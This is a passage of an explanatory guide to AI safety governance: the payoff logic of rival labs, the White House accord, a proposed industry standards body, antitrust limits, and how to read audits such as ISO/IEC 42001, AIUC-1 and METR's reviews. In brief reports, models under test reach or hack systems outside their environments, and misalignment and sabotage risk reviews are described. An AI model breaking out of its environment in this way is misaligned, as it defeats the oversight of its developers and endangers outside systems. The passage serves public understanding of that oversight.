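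## Judging an agreement among rival companies

A company can estimate a risk carefully and still release a model it would rather hold back, because a rival is about to release something similar. Anthropic cited this kind of pressure as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. An agreement that also covers the rival could remove the pressure, but only if each company expects the other to comply.

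### Why rivals might want a common rule

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, each choose to be safe or lax. A safe firm tests thoroughly and waits until its safeguards are ready, while a lax one releases early. The table shows what each firm earns, with A's figure first.

| | B is safe | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A is lax | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If firm B is safe, firm A earns 8 by being safe and 10 by being lax. If B is lax, A earns 3 by being safe and 5 by being lax. A therefore earns 2 more by being lax whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both firms end up lax and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a company can sincerely want a common rule and still cut corners until there is one.

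A penalty can change the outcome. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, a lax firm loses pF on average. It then earns 10 − pF against a safe rival and 5 − pF against a lax one, compared with 8 and 3 if it were safe. In both cases the firm does better by being safe only if pF is more than 2, so even perfect detection makes no difference without a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 4. If they catch a tenth, it has to be more than 20, which is two and a half times what a firm earns when both are safe.

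Rivals can also punish each other without a regulator. Suppose the firms make the same choice every year, and B responds to any breach by being lax from then on. A gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 3 in every later year. A does better by keeping the agreement if it values each year's earnings at least 40% as much as the previous year's. If B takes an extra year to notice the breach, that threshold rises to about 63%. The threat is also weak against a company that expects to win a permanent lead by being first, because it may not care what its rivals do afterwards.

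All of this assumes that a firm gains by being lax. If a lax firm expected accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, it might earn only 7 against a safe rival. Each firm would then prefer to be safe as long as it trusted the other to be safe too, and evidence that the other firm was safe could replace a penalty. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seems to hold roughly this view. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him as saying there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". How much enforcement an agreement needs depends heavily on whether he is right.

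### What the White House accord asks for

The main agreement of this kind in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump published the text on social media. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

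The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in detail, but it had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table. The government's statement on the meeting names SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk, who signed the accord in September, runs both companies.

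| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
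| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The clause about hacking responds to cases, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

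Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have published safety frameworks and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft did join a looser pledge in December, the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten principles for "human-centred" AI. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) names Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other signatories. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord either. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A signatory that slows down to be safe could therefore lose customers to a company that made no such commitment.

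### Would the accord change what a company does?

The accord states no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 had the same gap. If the invented firms signed a pact like this, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty would be zero, unless a breach harmed them in some way outside the agreement.

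A signatory that failed to hire an auditor would probably face bad press and awkward questions from investors. If that damage were worth 5 in the invented example, the chance of detection would have to be above 40% to deter a breach. The mention of future laws is also a kind of threat, but a new law would apply to all six companies, including those that had kept their word. Each company might therefore rely on the others to behave well enough to prevent one.

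A bigger weakness is that the phrase "minimum internal standards" lets each company set its own minimum. Google could require a month of further tests after a dangerous result while Meta required a memo, and both would have done what they promised. The companies have not agreed on what "safe" means, so the accord is not yet a common rule in the sense of the payoff table.

The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which could help the board discover that staff have ignored a problem. But the published accounts mention no requirement for a company to show the reports to its rivals, the government or the public. If rivals cannot see a breach, they cannot respond to it, and a careful company gets little reassurance that the others are being careful too. How much an audit finds will also depend on the auditor's independence. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December,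 but there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

The dates make the accord easier to check than a promise to be responsible. The roadmap is the easiest part to check because the companies agreed to announce it. Anyone can look in January to see whether all six have announced one, and whether the roadmaps name particular controls or only restate the accord. A company could easily form a team and hire an auditor without naming the team's members or the auditor, so outsiders will have to ask.

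### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further and set up a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The proposal grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis proposed an American standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would at first share their most capable models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

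Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, but that plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and from Huang. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government did more. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord a few days after this report appeared, which suggests that they objected more to a regulator than to making promises.

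The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. By 24 September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. News reports up to early December mention no launch.

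Most of what is known about the plan comes from anonymous sources, so the details may change. They describe four jobs for the Authority:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company deploys a model
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

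The third could fix the main flaw in the White House accord if it set the same minimum for all signatories. The fourth would make a company's choice of auditor more meaningful.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how companies would become members. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models it evaluates, and the group expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round. The companies have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), and the reports do not describe what would happen to a company that broke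 the rules.

### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

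FINRA has real power because the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to be members. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally has to stop doing that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
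|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, in most cases | Not at first, but later a model would have to pass its tests before US release | Undecided |
| What can it do to a firm that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Eventually, keep a failing model off the US market | Not set out |
| Which federal agency oversees it? | The SEC | An agency to be chosen | None |

As reported, the Authority has none of FINRA's three main sources of strength. It could still write an expulsion clause, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or government buyers required membership. FINRA can also expel one of its roughly 3,000 member firms without much effect on itself, while a body founded by three companies would have great difficulty expelling any of them.

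Even FINRA's powers may not be enough. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". In the invented example, this is the case where the chance of detection times the penalty is below 2. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it.

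Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints and disciplinary cases and found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but the gap between 13 and zero is hard to dismiss. An AI body with weaker powers and fewer members would be at least as tempted to be lenient.

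### The case for letting companies police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that a federal law may be years away. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump opposes new federal legislation, Congress is deadlocked, and the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wait for a law, models may become more dangerous in the meantime. An imperfect body that starts work in 2027 could prevent accidents that would happen before a better one was ready.

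Companies can also pay for the work. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computing power and people whom AI companies are competing to hire. Hassabis argues that an industry-funded body could afford both. It could also replace old tests perhaps every quarter, much faster than a formal standards committee could. Eventually it would write tests that developers could not see in advance, so that they could not train models to pass them.

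A serious accident at one company would probably damage the others too, through new laws or a loss of public trust, so careful companies have a reason to watch careless ones. American nuclear operators reached that conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory once people know that it works. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions open.

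Hassabis's proposal, which included federal oversight and a route to compulsory tests, has had wide support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. They may not support a version without federal oversight or a route to compulsory tests.

### The case for a government referee

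Amodei wants the government to make the final decision on whether a model is released. His June essay proposed compulsory outside audits for models above a certain level of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Coin Insider, the essay compared frontier models to aeroplanes and said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan with Hassabis's because the agency Amodei proposes would have that power from the start.

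The government's power to block a release matters because a blocked firm earns nothing from that release, so the penalty grows with the profit at stake. In the invented example, a lax firm facing a safe rival would expect to earn less than 8 once the chance of a block was above 20%. Against a lax rival, the chance would have to be above 40%. Either is much easier to achieve than the detection rate a small fine would need. A law would also cover companies that refuse to sign any agreement, including foreign ones that want American customers.

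The payoff table includes only the two firms. If a lax release harms strangers, the firms may agree on a level of safety that suits them but is too low for the public. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a similar point about who bears the harm, and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks. His argument gained support on the day of the accord, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

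Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, accepts that starting with voluntary tests may be practical, but he wants independent audits of whether companies comply and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. This looks like the best version of the argument, because it lets people accept a voluntary scheme in the meantime. Amodei did much the same when he signed the White House accord and called it only "a start".

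The obvious weakness is the government. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because of past work at Anthropic. Without stable leadership and enough experts, an agency with the power to block a release could approve dangerous models and delay harmless ones. It could also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. A rule about sales also wouldn't cover a model that a government built for its own army.

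### Who might be shut out

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as agreeing that AI needs guardrails. He objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with those companies, but so does almost anyone in a position to notice the problem.

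Part of the worry is that the cost of a shared requirement weighs more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 10% if it earns $50 million. The large company might welcome an expensive requirement if it drives the small one out of business. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to find their own company's practices reasonable.

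Developers of open models have a more specific complaint, which is that a standard could rule out their models without mentioning them. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor users, close accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer can do none of these things once it has let people download the model's weights, so a standard that treated these measures as the normal way to be safe would exclude open models. Businesses and researchers who use open models to avoid depending on a few suppliers would then lose that option.

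Hassabis's proposal addresses some of these problems by exempting models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption deals with most of the cost problem, provided that someone neutral decides where the frontier begins. Under the Authority's plan, the Authority itself would decide. The board seats matter more for open models, but it is unclear from the reports on the Authority whether it has kept them. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will have trouble taking part in writing the standards at all. If these developers stay outside the first round, they would avoid the expense of evaluations for now but could later have to meet rules that their competitors wrote.

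However, a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether a small or a large company made it. If the most capable open models are close to the frontier, exempting them would make everyone else's safeguards less effective. A capability threshold, with help for small developers to pay for tests, would be fairer than an exemption based on company size or public weights.

### Where antitrust law sets limits

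Gomez's word "cartel" raises a legal question. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They usually judge technical standards case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. EU law has a similar ban but allows some agreements whose benefits consumers share.

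This suspicion of competitors makes sense given the payoff table. Two firms that agree to be safe each raise their payoff from 5 to 8. If they also agreed to release fewer products and charge more, they might each earn 9, and they would have a strong incentive to describe that as a safety measure too.

An agreement among rival companies can be illegal even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the Court did not accept this as a justification for preventing competition.

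A 1988 case is closer to the worry about open models. The National Fire Protection Association was considering a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies, although it had not broken the association's rules. If developers of closed models wrote a standard that excluded open ones, they would therefore need good technical evidence for the exclusion and a process in which their competitors had a fair say.

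The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test method or a warning about a security flaw is usually fairly safe. Exchanging planned prices or release dates is much riskier. A joint slowdown is also much riskier because it limits output. Hassabis listed it among the things a standards body might coordinate. A company can slow down alone without this legal risk, as Anthropic did in November.

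Government supervision can give an agreement among rivals some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. The three founders of the Standards Authority could not rely on that precedent for a joint slowdown unless Congress gave a federal agency a similar role.

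## Checking an audit or a certificate

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors. How far customers and officials can rely on a favourable report depends on details that may be missing from a press release, such as which models the auditor examined and whether the company could have stopped the auditor from publishing.

Much of what companies offer as evidence of safety is not an independent audit:

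- *The company's own declaration.* A developer reports that it has tested its model or met a standard. It knows its own systems best, but it also has a product to sell.
- *A customer's check.* A bank might send a questionnaire to an AI supplier, or inspect its security, before signing a contract. The bank has good reason to be careful, but it mostly asks about risks to the bank, and other customers rarely see the answers.
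- *An independent audit.* An outside body with no stake in the result does the checking.

Some checks fall in between. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models. A rival has the skills to find faults, but it may be lenient if it expects leniency in return.

### The chain behind a certificate

A certificate depends on several organisations. A standards committee writes the requirements. An auditor visits the company and gathers evidence. A certification body, which usually employs the auditor, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, vouches for the certification body.

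The company that wants a certificate pays the certification body, which could lose clients to a more lenient competitor if it fails too many of them. Accreditation counters that pressure, because a certifier that passes everyone could lose its accreditation. A reader can usually look up the certifier on the accreditation body's public list. The entry should name the right standard, since a firm accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. Sensiba, an audit firm, dates ANAB's first accreditation for AI management systems to September 2024, so the market is still new.

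### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, jobs and routines that an organisation uses to pursue its aims and correct its mistakes. For example, a company could create a small management system to stop its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice by writing a policy, putting a manager in charge, testing each new version, recording complaints and reviewing the results every year.

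ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have a management system for AI. The organisation must decide which activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, then choose controls to deal with them. It must also train staff, keep records, audit itself and have senior management review the results.

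An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, according to stateofai.pages.dev (2026), an unsigned guide for software buyers. The organisation can leave some out, but it must give its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. A customer who can get this document will probably learn more from it than from the certificate.

### How the certifier checks

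ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and check records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must correct any major failing before it gets a certificate, and the person who decides whether to grant it cannot be one of the auditors.

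Auditors look at samples, so they can miss violations. Suppose a company's policy requires an impact assessment before every release, and four of its last 40 releases had none. If the auditors pick eight of those 40 releases at random, they have about a 39% chance of missing all four.

A certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a shorter follow-up visit at least once a year and reassesses the whole system before the certificate expires. This schedule is reasonable for a company whose procedures change slowly, but a company could revise a document like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy several times between yearly visits.

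In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. IEC (2025) says the standard is meant to support these bodies' competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that their staff need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. Accreditation bodies can also use the standard as criteria for assessing certifiers (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025).

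The contents list of ISO/IEC (2025) includes conflicts of interest, outside experts, remote audits, complaints, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Rules and worked examples on how long an audit should take fill 14 of the 31 pages, as many as the main text. They probably get this much space because a certifier could otherwise win clients by offering quick, cheap audits. The full text costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025).

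### Which developers hold certificates

Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe in November 2024. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, six months before the rules for certifiers came out, and Microsoft announced one for its 365 Copilot products the same year. According to stateofai.pages.dev, OpenAI, Anthropic and the major cloud providers all "hold or are pursuing" certification as of April 2026. That phrase is not much use to a buyer, because a company pursuing a certificate may not have passed anything yet.

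Amazon's list shows why the scope matters. It includes Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Textract, which reads scanned documents. Someone who heard only that Amazon had a certificate might assume it covered everything the company does with AI, including how it trains its own frontier models. The certificate itself should state the scope, and ISO/IEC 42006 includes a template for one.

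Even a certificate with a wide scope does not show that a particular model is safe. For example, a developer's procedures might require a vice-president to approve any release that staff rate as high-risk. If tests showed that a new model gives substantial help with making a chemical weapon, staff could rate the risk as high, the vice-president could approve the release, and both could complete the required paperwork. An auditor could then find that the company followed its procedures, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be.

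The certificate still has some value. A developer that put nobody in charge of the risk, or kept no record of the decision, should fail the audit. Proper records would also make an accident much easier to investigate.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers certification, audits and insurance. Schellman, an audit firm that certifies agents against the standard, credits it to founders from Anthropic working with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

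AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with outside testing every quarter and a new certificate every year, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium. A tester might try to make an AI customer service agent reveal another customer's data or promise a refund it has no authority to give. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so a reader can learn little from a certificate without knowing its date.

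Most of the known AIUC-1 certificate holders build products for businesses. In May 2026, Schellman certified the agents of Fieldguide, which sells software for audit and advisory work (Bramwell, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Schellman is an audit firm, so a careful reader would ask whether it is also a Fieldguide customer. KPMG had one of its agents certified and lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Since June, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

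Many products of this kind run on a model that another company developed. An AIUC-1 certificate for the product covers how the agent behaved in the tests, but not how the model's developer trained the model or protects its weights. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model that company uses.

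AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A comment filed with CPPA, California's privacy regulator, describes SOC 2 as a report on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The two complement each other fairly well. A SOC 2 report could show whether a supplier limits which employees can see customer data, while AIUC-1 tests could show whether a stranger can get the supplier's AI agent to reveal that data.

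AIUC has more roles than an organisation in the ISO system would normally have. It owns the standard, approves the auditors and sells insurance to companies that use agents. These roles could make it lenient, because more certificates mean more business, or strict, because an insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail. Which effect is stronger depends on how much AIUC earns from each role and who pays the claims.

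### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews deal more directly with the severe risks that company frameworks cover. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each, METR judges whether the evidence supports Anthropic's argument that a particular risk is low. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first real audits of a frontier developer.

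The access behind these reviews has varied a lot. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review. In October 2026, METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report using only the internal version of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". Sixteen days later, METR published its review of the automated research section of the same report, for which Anthropic had also shared extensive private data. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed the August report could easily overestimate how closely it checked the misalignment section.

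The publication terms also changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. For the November review, METR says Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate | METR review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | How an organisation manages its AI work | An AI agent and the controls around it | A developer's argument that a risk is low |
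| Does the auditor test an AI system? | Not necessarily | Yes, every quarter | Not always, though METR can draw on its other tests |
| Who vouches for the auditor? | An accreditation body | AIUC | No formal body |
| What can the public read? | Usually the certificate | Usually the certificate or mark | METR's findings and reasons, minus any redactions |

### A checklist, applied to one review

You can ask the same seven questions about a certificate or a review. The table gives the answers for METR's 8 May 2026 review of what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research.

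| Question | Why ask it? | Answer for this review |
|---|---|---|
| What was the scope? | A good result for one model or office may not apply to the rest | Whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research |
| What were the criteria? | "Passed" means nothing without a standard to pass | Whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported its claims, and whether METR agreed with them |
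| What access did the auditor have? | The company may have chosen the evidence | The staff survey's questions, an internal review and some monitoring results, plus material from an earlier review |
| What is the date? | Models and safeguards change quickly | METR began on 6 March and finished both versions by 27 April |
| Who pays? | An auditor may not want to lose a client | METR is a non-profit that raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill for access |
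| Can the auditor publish freely? | Readers may see only the favourable reports | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
| What did the auditor leave out? | The most dangerous part may be missing | Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model; the sections on chemical and biological weapons; and whether Anthropic was right to withhold some evidence |

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed largely because its own tests supported the conclusion and because months had passed without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company could quote METR's agreement without mentioning its criticism of the evidence.

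The main problem was Anthropic's primary evidence, a survey of 16 of its employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low, because employees who put it at 40% would have given the same answer.

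Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, but it saw only summaries of them. It also noted that people may be less willing to suggest high risk in conversation than in a survey.

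METR's review has two versions. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the updated one, which assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey. It rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient, while the original found a significant problem with it. METR recommends the original because it covers the report as Anthropic first published it. Two readers could disagree about what METR found if they don't check which version they have.

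This review does well on the checklist, mostly because METR answered nearly all of the questions itself. For many certificates, several rows would be blank.

### Levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean a few weeks of testing or years of constant inspection. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell these audits apart. "Black-box" access lets auditors use a model without seeing its internal workings, while "white-box" access lets them see those as well.

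| Level | How long it takes | What auditors can see and do | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, with some safety filters off; a limited set of internal documents | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some view inside the systems, interviews across the company, and repeats of a sample of its own tests | The authors expected it by mid-2026, given enough investment |
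| 3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to investigate anything of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and management, enough to detect active deception | No |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At both levels, auditors could find honest mistakes but would be less likely to catch a company that was lying. The public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, and this has long caused trouble for financial auditors. A company should therefore not advertise passing a level 1 audit as proof that it hid nothing.

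Audits at higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit can be right about a chatbot and still miss a larger danger. The company might use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards, or keep the chatbot's model weights on a poorly secured server. An engineer might also change a filter the week after the tests. To deal with such changes, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

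The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could all expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. It still provides useful terms for describing audits. If a signatory of the White House accord announces that it has passed an external audit, asking "at what level?" is a quick way to find out what the audit involved. Jurkovic and colleagues' October review, for example, used a single internal document, so it lacked the model testing that level 1 normally includes.

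### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing. Desai, who runs Schellman, complains that it also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then audits them.

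Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). One of his arguments is that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms sell audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, a conflict of interest that Desai's article discloses. But people who don't sell audits have similar worries. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

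The complaint therefore seems right, but if the accord accepted only accredited firms, it would favour those that already certify management systems. Some of them may never have tested whether a model can help to build a weapon. The accord might also exclude groups like METR, which have that experience but no accreditation. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists, and that accreditation could have several tiers and specialties.

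Somebody would still have to decide which auditors are good enough. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would accredit them, but its founders are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies under audit would help choose who may audit them. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

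The hardest problem is that auditors depend on money from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. To reduce this pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

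They also want other ways of paying for audits. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. All six signatories could instead pay into a common fund, with an outside body assigning the auditors, so that an auditor could report bad news without losing a client.

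## Finding out which promises the law enforces

If an auditor finds that a company broke its own safety framework, the legal consequences depend on where the company does business. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a broken promise can also be a breach of the law. The European Union sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised, and a shared code of practice explains them in detail. A company that promised little and did little might therefore comply with California's law and still be in serious legal trouble in the EU.

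### How California turns a company's framework into law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

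Only large developers have to write a framework. A start-up that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations but earned $80 million would still have to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a start-up that ignores these duties.

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

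A large developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects:

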